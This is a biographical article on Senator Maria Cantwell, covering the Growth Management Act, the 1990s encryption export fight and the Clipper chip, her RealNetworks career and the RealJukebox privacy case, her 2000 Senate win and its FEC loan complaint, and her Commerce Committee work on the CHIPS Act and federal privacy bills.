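# Maria Cantwell: from technology executive to leader of the Senate Commerce Committee

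## Early offices and the encryption dispute of 1993–1994

Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, is the junior US senator from Washington State and has held her seat since January 2001. She works on technology mainly through the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee), which handles most technology, science, communications and transport bills. From 2021 to 2025 she was its chair, the majority-party senator who leads the committee and sets its agenda. Since January 2025 she has been its ranking member, the senior minority-party senator on the committee.

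| Years | Office |
|---|---|
| 1987–1993 | Washington House of Representatives, 44th district |
| 1993–1995 | US House of Representatives, Washington's 1st district |
| 2001–present | US Senate |
| 2013–2014 | Chair, Senate Indian Affairs Committee |
| 2014–2015 | Chair, Senate Small Business Committee |
| 2015–2019 | Ranking member, Senate Energy Committee |
| 2019–2021 | Ranking member, Commerce Committee |
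| 2021–2025 | Chair, Commerce Committee |
| 2025–present | Ranking member, Commerce Committee |

In the gap between 1995 and 2001 she worked as an executive at the streaming company RealNetworks.

### The state House and the Growth Management Act

Cantwell earned a bachelor's degree in public administration at Miami University in Ohio, then worked on political campaigns, first on Jerry Springer's unsuccessful 1982 run for governor of Ohio. In 1983 she moved to Seattle to work for Alan Cranston, a California senator who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination and lost. She settled in the suburb of Mountlake Terrace, where she led a successful campaign for a new library in 1986. That November she won a seat in the state House with 54% of the vote. She won re-election with 66% in 1988 and 61% in 1990.

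Her largest piece of work in the state House was the Growth Management Act of 1990. Until then, most Washington cities and counties could choose whether to plan their land use, and the area around Puget Sound was growing fast. The act required planning only in counties of more than 50,000 people that had grown by over 10% in ten years, counties of any size that had grown by over 20%, and the cities inside those counties, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SHB 2929* (1990). Small counties in the faster-growing group could opt out.

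A city under the rule had to adopt a comprehensive plan by July 1, 1993, covering land use, housing, public facilities, transportation and utilities. The plan had to allow building at urban densities, and the city then had twelve months to bring its zoning into line. Counties drew the boundaries of urban growth areas and could permit only non-urban growth outside them. In return, these cities and counties gained the power to charge developers impact fees for roads, parks, schools and fire protection. Every city and county in the state, growing or not, had to designate farmland, timberland, mineral land and environmentally critical areas by September 1, 1991.

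Cantwell was the bill's first-named sponsor and chaired the House Trade and Economic Development Committee. The Washington Secretary of State's *Archives Treasure #2* lists her among the six women, all committee chairs, who shaped the House version. Speaker Joe King nicknamed them the "Steel Magnolias" after a film of the time. The Courier-Herald's *A short history of the GMA* (2009) calls Cantwell their leader.

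The hard bargaining came later, in a conference committee of six legislators who had to reconcile the House and Senate versions. In Robison's *Representative Busse Nutley* (2005), Nutley, the only House Democrat on the committee besides Cantwell, described 22 straight days of negotiation, "sometimes very nasty", in which the six questioned witnesses of their own choosing and produced a draft that everyone outside the room disliked. They kept the bill's philosophy and rewrote the rest to make it workable. Nutley credits a senator, Larry Vognild, with saving the natural-resource provisions, and says that she and a Republican, John Betrozoff, worked out the impact fees. Cantwell's share of the text is therefore hard to isolate, though she attended the whole negotiation and her name was at the top of the bill. The final version passed the House 72–21 and the Senate 32–16.

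The act had no enforcement mechanism. Futurewise, an advocacy group that grew out of the citizens' campaign for growth controls, still describes this as the act's main shortcoming at the time. A second law in 1991 created hearing boards to settle disputes over compliance. Cantwell was again the first-named sponsor, this time at the governor's request, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1025* (1991).

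### Why software exports became her issue

In November 1992, Cantwell beat Gary Nelson, a Republican state senator, by 55% to 42% and became the first Democrat in 40 years to win Washington's 1st congressional district, where Microsoft had its headquarters. American software companies then held about 75% of the world market, and many earned more than half of their revenue abroad, so a rule limiting what they could sell to foreigners was both a local and a national problem.

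The federal government classed software that could encrypt data, or scramble it so that only the holder of a key can read it, as a munition. The State Department decided which products companies could export, working closely with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and signals intelligence service. Cantwell could seek changes to these rules because she sat on the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that was about to rewrite the main export law.

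### How the Clipper chip worked

The export rules became entangled with a second policy. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a government-designed encryption device for telephones and similar equipment. The chip used key escrow, in which someone holds copies of encryption keys so that the government can decrypt messages when it has legal authority.

1. The chip scrambled a call with Skipjack, an algorithm that the NSA had designed and kept classified. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, and the same key locked and unlocked the conversation.
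2. Each chip also had its own key, in two parts. The Treasury Department was to hold one part. The other would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards.
3. With each call the chip transmitted a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, containing what an eavesdropper with the chip's key would need to recover the key to that call.
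4. Police who had a warrant would intercept the call, identify the chip and request both parts of its key. Merging the two parts let them decrypt the conversation.

Courts could already authorize wiretaps, and the government argued that strong encryption threatened to make them useless. RCR Wireless' *Clinton Administration Revises Position on Chip Encryption Technology*, a trade report, gives drug trafficking and domestic terrorism as the crimes officials had in mind. Splitting the key between two agencies and requiring a warrant was supposed to give everyone else better protection than an ordinary telephone offered. The administration argued that even terrorists would buy phones with this encryption, because they have to talk to banks and suppliers and would need whatever system those people used.

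That answer works only if nearly everyone uses Clipper. But officially the chip was voluntary, as NIST repeated in written answers to the Senate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1994), a digital civil-liberties group, argued that the government meant to use federal purchasing and other official encouragement to push the private market toward escrow without a formal mandate.

Software firms objected because they expected foreign customers to refuse a product with built-in access for American agencies. Markoff (1994), in the New York Times article *Administration Reverses Itself on Wiretapping Technology*, reported that they also feared the government would use its preference for Clipper to keep blocking exports of more popular encryption. Privacy advocates objected that outsiders could not check Skipjack for a hidden way in because it was secret, and that a store of everyone's keys was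 dangerous no matter who guarded it.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a scientist at AT&T Bell Labs, showed that the chip could not guarantee the police access it was designed to provide. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the access field. It had just 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep trying false fields until one passed. A user could then have Skipjack's full protection while the police received a useless field.

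### The export bill and Gore's letter

Cantwell introduced H.R. 3627 in November 1993. The bill dealt with exports and did not address the chip. In her remarks in the Congressional Record, Cantwell (1993) described three changes. The Commerce Department would take sole charge of exports of information-security products, except those designed for military use or codebreaking. Software on general sale would no longer need an individual export license merely because it contained encryption. Commerce would have to license exports of other encryption software to commercial users in any country where it already approved such exports to banks. Controls on exports to embargoed countries and countries of terrorist concern would remain, and Commerce could refuse a license on substantial evidence that a buyer would divert the software to military or terrorist use.

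Her main argument was that the export controls did not keep encryption out of foreign hands. Her subcommittee had heard that more than 200 encryption products were on sale from 20 foreign countries, and anyone could carry American software abroad on a floppy disk or send it over a telephone line. She compared the policy to shutting the barn door after the horses had left. She also said that software companies stood to lose $6–9 billion a year, a figure that came from the companies themselves. The argument about availability is the stronger of the two, but it is not conclusive. Foreigners who looked for encryption could find it, but intelligence agencies might still lose a good deal of intelligence if encryption came built into mass-market software.

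The bill moved quickly at first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked its readers to write in support, and more than 5,600 messages followed. On May 18, 1994, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a general export bill that included Cantwell's provision. The government's information agency reported that the NSA opposed the provision and that an unnamed official ranked it as the administration's biggest problem with the export bill (Odessey, 1994, *Encryption Dispute Persists as Export-Control Bill Advances*).

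On June 14 the House Intelligence Committee voted unanimously to strip the looser controls from the bill. In *My conversation with Greg Frasier (House Intelligence Committee)*, Bukys (1994) described telephoning a committee aide, who attributed the decision to national security and the legitimate needs of law enforcement. Cantwell had allies elsewhere in the House. Jack Brooks, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, attacked the administration's policy on the floor the next day in a statement titled *Encryption Policy Endangers U.S. Competitiveness in Global Marketplace*. In July the Rules Committee agreed to allow amendments, so Cantwell could try to restore her provision when the bill reached the full House.

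It got there on July 20, according to the chronology in Safdar (1994), in *HR 3937 now a dead end; House Rules Comm results*, a bulletin from a group that tracked telecommunications bills. Vice President Al Gore's letter to Cantwell has the same date. She had earlier written to him to oppose the chip and had been negotiating with the administration over exports. Gore (1994) now offered her the following:

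- Clipper was a federal standard for telephones, and the administration would look for other technology for computer and video networks.
- The replacement could run in software, would use no classified algorithm, and would be voluntary and exportable.
- Private companies could hold the keys, with strict liability for releasing them without legal authority.
- The administration would carry out two studies of export controls and reassess the rules in light of them.

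His concessions were limited. Any new system would still need key escrow, Clipper would remain in place for telephones, and the export controls would not change during the studies. The first study was due 150 days after Congress passed the wider export bill, which it had not yet done. NIST expected research on the software system to take at least two or three years. Cantwell accepted and did not offer her amendment, which Safdar wrote ended the bill's chance of liberalizing encryption exports that year.

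### Did she end support for the chip?

Biographical accounts often credit Cantwell with helping to persuade the administration to drop Clipper, and some reporting from the time supports this. Markoff called the letter an "abrupt and significant reversal" and the apparent result of a compromise with her. Nathan Myhrvold, a Microsoft vice president, told him that she had gone head-to-head with the powers that be "and they blinked". Myhrvold was not neutral, but the timing suggests that the threat of a floor vote gave her some leverage.

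Others who read the letter that week considered it much less significant. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, an opponent of Clipper, wrote in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter* that it "represents no change in policy" (Leahy, 1994). He pointed out that the administration had promised a voluntary, exportable, unclassified software system in February and had since held only a few meetings about it. He added that the telephone standard also covered faxes and slow computer data sent over telephone lines. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, objected that the deal kept key escrow and called the outcome "not a victory for freedom or privacy" (EPIC, 1994).

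The Electronic Frontier Foundation was more hopeful, for a reason Leahy did not really address in his statement. The government had planned a family of products around Skipjack, including a card called Tessera for data and email. If computer networks were going to use something else, nobody had much reason to buy the telephone version, which now had no upgrade path. The group called Clipper "a dead end" and credited Cantwell, Leahy, the software industry and grassroots campaigners.

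Meeks (1994), in *Jacking in from the "Where's Middle Ground?" Port*, credits still more people. Unnamed sources in the administration told him that moderates there had been pressing for a less intrusive plan for months, and that Blaze's discovery had weakened the NSA's position and credibility. By this account, others had already made the administration more open to the change Cantwell wanted.

Later events also count against the strong version of the claim. The administration continued to back the chip for telephones, and it held on to the underlying idea of recoverable keys for at least two more years. In July 1996 it was still offering looser export controls in exchange for industry's help in building a key recovery system (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Clinton Administration Fact Sheet*, 1996). Clipper had faded by then for lack of customers, and the Justice Department was the only significant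 buyer of phones that contained it. Cantwell seems to have helped confine the chip to telephones and win better terms for whatever came after it.

### Two votes and a defeat

During her single House term, Cantwell also supported the tax increases in President Clinton's budget of 1993, although many of her fellow Democrats voted against it. She voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which created a free-trade area between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

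In November 1994 Rick White, a Republican lawyer, beat Cantwell 52% to 48%. Republicans won control of the House that year, and Washington was among their best states. Democrats had held eight of its nine seats, and five of those incumbents lost, including House Speaker Tom Foley. A swing that large makes it hard to attribute her defeat to her budget vote, let alone to encryption. White took up much the same subject in office and founded the Congressional Internet Caucus.

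## RealNetworks and the 2000 Senate election

After her defeat, Cantwell said she was leaving politics. Rob Glaser, a political ally and former Microsoft vice president, offered her a job at Progressive Networks, the Seattle company he had founded in 1994. The company renamed itself RealNetworks in September 1997, shortly before it went public.

### What the company sold

In the mid-1990s most people reached the internet over telephone lines that were too slow for sound, so listeners had to download a whole recording before playing any of it. Progressive Networks gave the example of a 25-minute wait for five minutes of audio. Its first product, RealAudio, streamed recordings, playing them while the data was still arriving. Alben (2000), the company's vice president of government affairs, compared this to broadcast radio.

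RealNetworks' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997), the prospectus for its share sale, describes how the system worked. A server compressed the recording, cut it into small packets and sent them out. The listener's program, RealPlayer, collected packets briefly before playing them, so that it could ask the server to resend any missing ones. If a packet still did not arrive, the player filled the gap with an estimate based on the surrounding packets. The player and server exchanged information about the connection throughout, and when a video connection got worse, the server sent less of the picture to protect the sound.

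RealNetworks gave away its basic player and charged for server software, advertising and a better player. By September 1997 it estimated that users had downloaded more than 18 million copies of the free player, and it had sold over 200,000 copies of the paid one. Revenue rose from $1.8 million in 1995 to $14 million in 1996, though the company lost money in both years. Microsoft had bought a minority stake in RealNetworks and licensed some of the company's technology, but also sold a rival product. RealNetworks warned investors that Microsoft would probably build streaming into its web browser, perhaps at no extra charge.

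### Cantwell's job

Cantwell was a consultant to RealNetworks from February to April 1995, vice president of marketing until July 1997, and then senior vice president for "Consumer and E-Commerce". Some accounts call her vice president of marketing and others senior vice president for consumer products because they describe different years. The consumer and e-commerce divisions sold the company's programs over the internet and ran its online shop, RealStore, which also sold other firms' multimedia tools.

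Biographical accounts credit Cantwell with the live internet broadcast of a 1995 baseball game between the Seattle Mariners and the New York Yankees. The broadcast was the start of Major League Baseball on the internet. Engineers built the technology, and Cantwell, as head of marketing, more likely helped arrange and promote the event.

RealNetworks, her new employer, told investors that export controls on encryption might apply to its products and that future key escrow laws might hurt its business. One of its directors was Mitchell Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed her export bill.

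### The RealJukebox case

RealJukebox was a free program for playing CDs, recording them onto a computer and organizing the music. It came out in May 1999, when a million people downloaded it in ten days, according to MTV's *Digital Flashback* (2000). The privacy dispute over it began on November 1, 1999. Some biographies mistakenly date the dispute to 1998, before the program was released.

Richard Smith, a software developer who investigated privacy problems, discovered that the program was sending information to RealNetworks without telling its users. The Register (1999) reported that the information included:

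- the CDs a person listened to
- how many songs the person had recorded on the hard drive
- the type of portable music player in use
- the person's musical preferences
- a serial number, called a Globally Unique Identifier, that the program received when the user registered it.

The serial number was the most serious part because RealNetworks could in principle use it to connect a listening history to the name a user had given at registration. Without it, the company would have had only statistics about anonymous listeners. About 12 million people used the program, according to The Irish Times' *US should protect citizens from online profiling*.

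RealNetworks released an update the same day that stopped the program from sending potentially identifying data without consent. It also apologized, rewrote its privacy statement, and later submitted to outside audits. In its *Form 10-Q* (1999), a quarterly report to investors, RealNetworks acknowledged that the program had been able to send the data but maintained that the company had never logged or stored identifiable information about anyone's music. If so, the harm was smaller than the first reports suggested, but users had no way to check. In *A perfect example*, a column for the trade paper Network World, Bradner (1999) credited the company with acting quickly but called its "total obliviousness" to privacy breathtaking.

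RealNetworks had some warning. When Intel's Pentium III chip was still new, Seattle Weekly's *Media Player and privacy* reported that streaming players, including RealNetworks' own, already assigned identifying numbers to their users.

Users filed fourteen lawsuits between November 1999 and March 2000, alleging invasion of privacy, fraud and breach of contract, among other things. The company's main defense was that users had accepted a license agreement that sent disputes to private arbitration. Quimbee's *In re RealNetworks*, a summary of the federal case, explains that the agreement placed arbitration in Washington State, made the user pay the costs and did not provide for class claims. Few people would pursue a small individual loss on those terms.

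A federal court in Illinois put the combined federal cases on hold because of the agreement. Plaintiffs dropped all the state cases except one in California, where a trial judge declined to follow a Washington court's order to arbitrate. RealNetworks told investors in mid-2002 that this dispute was still before an appeals court. Biographical accounts say the company settled several of the suits out of court. The rulings through mid-2002 decided where users could bring their claims but left open whether the data collection had been legal.

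Cantwell was a senior executive on the consumer side of the business throughout, so RealJukebox was close to her own work. That does not show that she chose to collect the data or knew about it, and the company named no individual as responsible when it described the case to investors. Biographers report that the episode shaped her views on privacy and her later opposition to the Bush administration's surveillance policies after the September 11 attacks. She was already interested in privacy, having opposed the Clipper chip five years earlier, but the episode gave her experience of a privacy failure from inside the company responsible. She later wrote privacy bills.

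### The primary against Deborah Senn

In October 1999, the month before the RealJukebox story broke, Cantwell had formed a committee to explore a Senate run. She entered the race on January 19, 2000, to challenge Slade Gorton, the Republican incumbent, who was seeking his fourth term. Her main Democratic opponent was Deborah Senn, the state insurance commissioner, who had been running for about a year and had the support of the state labor council and the abortion-rights group NARAL.

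Both women campaigned on privacy. Senn pointed to her protection of medical records as commissioner, while Cantwell promoted internet privacy and cited her opposition to the Clipper chip. In their debates, Senn attacked RealNetworks and Cantwell's role in running it. Cantwell replied that Senn seemed to want to run against RealNetworks and was uninformed about the internet, which did not address Senn's complaint about what the company had done.

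Cantwell won the nomination despite the issue. In a July poll she led Senn by only 21% to 12%, with a quarter of voters choosing someone else or undecided. That month she borrowed money for television advertising. In the September primary, in which candidates of every party appeared on one ballot, Gorton received 44%, Cantwell 37% and Senn 13%. The Democrats together won more votes than the Republicans, which suggested that Gorton was vulnerable.

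### Paying for the campaign with stock

Cantwell made campaign finance reform a central issue. She refused contributions from political action committees (PACs), which collect donations from people connected to a company, union or cause and pass them to candidates. She could afford to because of her RealNetworks shares, which had traded above $90 in early 2000. Press reports put her wealth that year at $40–80 million.

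She put $10.3 million of her own money into the race during 2000, according to the Associated Press' *Cantwell trims campaign debt*. About $6.5 million came from selling stock. The rest matches the $3.8 million that she borrowed from U.S. Bank through two lines of credit:

| Date | Credit limit | Amount borrowed | Basis for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | Her overall wealth, with a second mortgage on her home |
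| September 2000 | $4 million | $3.2 million | RealNetworks stock |

Gorton accused Cantwell of trying to buy her way into the Senate. The criticism had some merit, since a candidate without a fortune would have found it much harder to refuse PAC money, as she did. She responded mainly by presenting herself as someone who understood the modern economy, and said Gorton offered "19th-century solutions to 21st-century problems". They also argued over Social Security, prescription drugs, dams and gun control.

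### The count

On election night, November 7, Cantwell had a tiny lead. Gorton passed her the next day, and by the second week of counting absentee ballots he was ahead by 12,500 votes. Later ballots, many from the Seattle area, put Cantwell back in front. When the state certified the count on November 22, she led by 1,953 votes. A gap of only 0.08% meant an automatic recount, and she came out of it 2,229 votes ahead.

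| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | 1,199,437 | 48.73% |
| Slade Gorton (Republican) | 1,197,208 | 48.64% |
| Jeff Jared (Libertarian) | 64,734 | 2.63% |

Cantwell carried only five of the state's 39 counties. She won King County, which contains Seattle, by more than 153,000 votes and lost the rest of the state by slightly less.

Cantwell's spending may well have decided the race, but the margin was so small that almost anything else that moved a few thousand voters could have done the same. Ralph Nader, the Green Party's presidential candidate, received about 103,000 votes in Washington, and his party had no Senate candidate. Nader later said that Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, had credited Nader's campaign with helping Cantwell by bringing out voters who then supported her. Jared's vote total was 29 times the final margin.

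Her victory left the Senate divided 50–50, so control depended on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. When the recount in her race ended, the presidential election was still undecided, and the next vice president could have been either the Republican Dick Cheney or the Democrat Joe Lieberman. Cheney won, which gave Republicans control. If Gorton had kept his seat, they would have had 51 senators and would not have needed Cheney's vote.

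### The debt and the loan complaint

RealNetworks stock lost about 80% of its value within months. When the $3.2 million loan came due in March 2001, Cantwell could not repay it and had to renegotiate. She still refused PAC money while raising funds to pay off the campaign's $4.2 million debt, and she supplied most of the repayment herself. In the first half of 2001 she lent the campaign another $3.5 million. The Associated Press added this to her earlier spending for a total of $13.8 million, which seems to count much of the bank's money twice, once when she borrowed it and again when she repaid it. Her campaign still owed her about $2 million a decade later, when RealNetworks shares were worth about $3.40, according to Roll Call's *Cantwell Still Owed $2M From Her 2000 Campaign* (2011).

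In April 2001 the National Legal and Policy Center, a nonprofit that campaigns on government ethics, filed a complaint asking the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to investigate the loans. The commission decided the case in January 2004, voting 6–0 to accept the recommendations in its *First General Counsel's Report*.

The National Legal and Policy Center's *Complaint* first alleged that the $600,000 loan was illegal because the house securing it was worth only $375,000. Campaign loans normally need collateral worth at least as much as the loan, but the rules let the FEC consider a borrower's whole situation. The FEC's lawyers disregarded the house, which the bank had accepted as collateral for tax reasons when the credit line was only $70,000. They treated the loan as unsecured and found that Cantwell's wealth made repayment likely enough. Her accountant had reported more than $25 million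 in available assets and over $7 million in income and compensation the year before.

The group also argued that the bank had charged her too little interest. Both loans were at its prime rate, a benchmark for lending to good customers, and a special discount would have been an illegal corporate contribution. U.S. Bank provided a comparison with similar clients in the region, and the lawyers concluded that it usually charged them prime. The commission therefore found no reason to believe that Cantwell, her campaign or the bank had broken the law on corporate contributions.

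The third allegation, late disclosure, was correct. The campaign had reported the money as coming from Cantwell when it should have named the bank and described the terms. These details were due in mid-October 2000, but the campaign filed them on January 30, 2001, after the FEC had written to it twice. The campaign told the commission that it had misunderstood the form and had prepared the correction before the letters arrived. The commission found reason to believe that the campaign committee and its treasurer had broken the reporting rules. Its lawyers thought the error was inadvertent, and the commission sent a letter of admonishment with no fine.

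The complaint suggested that prompt disclosure might have changed the election, since a shift of fewer than 1,500 votes would have reversed the result. Voters already knew that Cantwell was spending millions on her own campaign, and her reports had included the sums, but the reports did not show that a bank had supplied more than a third of the money.

Some later accounts place the FEC's ruling in the last weeks of the campaign, more than three years too early. Roll Call's *FEC Senator Violated Finance Law* (2004) attributed the violation to Cantwell personally, relaying a statement from the group that had filed the complaint. But the official case record, the FEC's *MUR #5198*, lists the reporting finding only against her campaign committee and its treasurer.

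## Leading the Senate Commerce Committee

Cantwell first became known in the Senate for her work on energy. Traders at Enron and other companies had manipulated the western power market in 2000 and 2001, and the bankrupt Enron later tried to charge Washington ratepayers millions of dollars for electricity it had never delivered. Her official Senate Commerce Committee biography credits her with leading the effort that stopped this, and Congress included her ban on energy-market manipulation in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. That December, Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, tried to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to oil drilling through a defense spending bill. Cantwell led a filibuster against the plan, and Stevens got 56 of the 60 votes he needed to end it. Republicans opened the refuge in 2017 through a tax bill that needed only a simple majority. Cantwell led the Indian Affairs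 and Small Business committees and was the senior Democrat on Energy before becoming the senior Democrat on Commerce in 2019. When Democrats took the Senate in 2021, she became the first woman to chair the Commerce Committee.

### What the chair controls

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who succeeded her as chair, puts the committee's jurisdiction at forty percent of the economy in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*. The committee also handles consumer protection, and it oversees more than 20 federal bodies, including these:

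| Agency | Main work |
|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement and technical standards |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Grants for research, mostly at universities |
| NASA | Space exploration and aeronautics |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection, including privacy, and competition |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic control and the safety of aircraft |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Broadcasting, telephone and internet networks |

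The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee decides which subjects get a hearing, chooses most of the witnesses, and picks the bills for each markup, the meeting where the committee amends bills and votes on whether to send them to the full Senate. An older edition of the *Rules of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* set regular meetings for the first and third Wednesdays of the month and let the chair call others at will. A bill that the chair leaves off the agenda usually goes no further, however many senators support it.

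The committee also holds hearings and votes on the president's choices to run these agencies before the full Senate considers them. As chair, Cantwell could schedule votes on nominees but could not always secure the support to approve them. The committee split 14–14 in March 2022 over Gigi Sohn, President Biden's nominee to the FCC, who withdrew in March 2023 after waiting 16 months. Phil Washington, Biden's choice to lead the FAA, withdrew the same month. Cantwell had called off the committee's vote on him because he lacked the support to pass.

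The minority has less leverage. In April 2025 Cantwell supported Olivia Trusty, a Republican nominee to the FCC, and said she would continue to as long as the Senate kept supporting nominees from both parties. The Senate confirmed Trusty that June. By November 2026, when the committee held a hearing for another Republican nominee, the FCC had one Democrat left. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) records that committee Democrats were still asking then for a paired Democratic nominee.

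### Subpoenas and requests

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and here the Commerce Committee gives its ranking member an unusually strong position. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide, sets out the procedure:

1. The chair notifies the ranking member of a planned subpoena.
2. If the ranking member approves, or does not object within 72 hours (weekends excluded), the chair can issue it.
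3. If the ranking member objects, the chair needs a vote of the committee.
4. That vote requires a majority of members to be present, including at least one from the minority.

The last step lets a united minority block a subpoena by staying away. Most House chairs, by contrast, can issue subpoenas on their own.

Cantwell had used the rule as ranking member in October 2020, when Roger Wicker, then the Republican chair, wanted to compel the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter to testify about the legal protection for websites that carry other people's posts. She objected at first, then voted for the subpoenas after Wicker added privacy and the platforms' dominance over news media to the hearing's subjects. Cruz wanted to end this check in 2025. *Republicans question giving Cruz broad subpoena power* (Leonard, 2025) reported that some of his Republican colleagues were reluctant to break with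 long precedent. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a November 2026 briefing from another law firm, Jenner & Block, still listed Commerce among the committees that generally need the ranking member's agreement or a vote to issue subpoenas.

A ranking member can slow a chair's investigation but cannot compel anyone to cooperate with her own. When Cruz was ranking member, for example, the operator of Boston's airport ignored his questions about housing migrants there. After he became chair, he scheduled a vote on a subpoena, and the operator agreed to produce the documents before the committee met. Two other organizations had given in as soon as he announced the vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, a press release about that meeting.

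On December 3, 2026, Cantwell asked Cruz and Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, to hold a joint public hearing with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17. She had to ask because only the two chairs could call the joint hearing. In her letter, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026), she accused Lutnick's department of weakening safeguards against the diversion of advanced AI chips to China. She also accused it of letting companies with ties to China's military use such chips through data centers abroad.

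### The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was the largest law of Cantwell's time as chair. The American share of world semiconductor manufacturing had fallen from 37% in 1990 to about 12%, and chip shortages during the pandemic had stopped car production lines. Supporters also worried that China was catching up in research.

The science half began as a bill by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Cantwell's committee amended it and approved it 24–4 in May 2021. The Senate added money for chip factories and passed the package the next month, but the House wrote a very different version. In 2022 Cantwell chaired the conference committee of more than 100 legislators that tried to reconcile the two versions but never finished. By July, Senate leaders were preparing to pass the semiconductor money with little else, and Cantwell was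 among those who pressed them to restore the research programs. The combined bill passed the Senate 64–33, with 17 Republicans in favor, and the House 243–187.

The usual figure for the whole act, about $280 billion, combines authorizations and appropriations. An authorization sets up a program and states how much Congress may later spend on it, while an appropriation provides the money. The Commerce Committee writes authorizations, but appropriations come from a different committee, normally one year at a time.

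| Part of the act | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives for building chip factories | $39 billion | Appropriated |
| Commerce Department chip research | $11 billion | Appropriated |
| Defense, international and workforce funds for chips | $2.7 billion | Appropriated |
| 25% tax credit for chip investment | About $24 billion (estimate) | Tax reduction, no appropriation needed |
| National Science Foundation, 2023–2027 | $81 billion | Authorized |
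| Regional technology hubs | $10 billion | Authorized |

The semiconductor companies could therefore count on their $52.7 billion. The act also authorized about $170 billion over five years for the research agencies, roughly half of it on top of their existing budgets, but Congress did not provide most of the increase. For 2024 the act authorized $15.6 billion for the NSF, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, less than the year before, under spending limits that Biden and House Republicans had agreed on in 2023. Congress initially provided $500 million for the technology hubs, which were supposed to spread high-tech industry beyond a few coastal cities.

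So the part of the law closest to Cantwell's committee was also the part that later Congresses could most easily neglect. This reflects the committee's limited power more than a failure in her negotiating, though she was chair in 2024 and her party controlled the Senate. The appropriated half also had critics, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who voted against the act because it gave public money to profitable chipmakers with too few conditions. Cantwell still defends its purpose, and in the Lutnick letter she argued that giving China access to advanced chips undermines what Congress was paying for.

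### Three privacy bills

Cantwell spent more time on privacy, but no law resulted. The United States has federal privacy rules for particular kinds of information, such as medical records, but no general law on what companies may do with personal data. California passed its own in 2018, and other states followed. Two disputes have dominated negotiations over a national law since then. Republicans and most businesses want federal law to override state law, known as preemption, so that companies face one set of rules. Many Democrats want a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law instead of relying on the FTC or a state attorney general.

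In late 2019 Cantwell and three other Democrats introduced the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act. It would have given people the right to see, correct, delete and move their data, required companies to get consent before processing sensitive information, and limited collection to what a company needed. People could have sued for $100 to $1,000 per violation per day. The bill would also have barred companies from forcing privacy complaints into arbitration, the defense RealNetworks had used in the RealJukebox cases. Wicker's rival draft would have overridden state privacy laws entirely and not let individuals sue. Neither bill left the committee.

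The next serious attempt came from the House in 2022, when Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, agreed on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Wicker supported it in the Senate, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 that July. Cantwell refused to take it up. She objected mainly to its enforcement. Early drafts made people wait four years before they could sue, and the committee's version still made them wait two. Companies could also continue to require arbitration for most adults.

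Negotiations resumed after Republicans won the House and McMorris Rodgers became chair of its commerce committee. In April 2024 she and Cantwell released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. Cantwell accepted broad preemption, which she had rejected in 2019, and McMorris Rodgers accepted stronger rights to sue.

| Bill | State privacy laws | Private lawsuits | Forced arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
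| Cantwell's bill, 2019 | Stronger state laws survive | Yes, without a waiting period | Banned |
| House bill, 2022 (committee version) | Mostly preempted | Yes, after two years | Allowed for most adults |
| Cantwell–McMorris Rodgers draft, 2024 | Mostly preempted | Yes, once the law takes effect | Banned for minors and for substantial privacy harms |

Cruz, by then the ranking member, opposed the compromise's right to sue as a gift to trial lawyers and objected to giving the FTC more power. California officials opposed preemption because it would override their own law. In June, hoping to win over Republicans, House negotiators removed the draft's civil rights protections and its rules on algorithms. Civil rights groups then withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders remained opposed. On June 27, McMorris Rodgers canceled her committee's markup minutes before it was due to start.

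Cantwell held a hearing two weeks later, on July 11, titled "The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant". She argued that AI made the lack of a privacy law more harmful, since developers had a new reason to collect personal data and better tools for exploiting it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the committee that AI lets companies infer sensitive facts from data that looks harmless, such as a pregnancy from a shopping history. This weakens any law that protects only a fixed list of sensitive categories. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued for strict limits on collecting data. Morgan Reed, who represented app developers, wanted a single national standard to replace the growing number of state laws. Cruz restated his objections. The hearing gave Cantwell's case some publicity, but she did not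 follow it with a markup. McMorris Rodgers retired, and the proposal died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Cantwell's critics think 2022 was the real chance to pass a national privacy law. The House bill had near-unanimous support in its committee, and dozens of consumer and civil rights groups had urged a floor vote. It also had the backing of Wicker, her Republican counterpart, an advantage she never had again. In their view, she rejected a good bill to hold out for a better one and got neither, while people in most states had no general privacy law.

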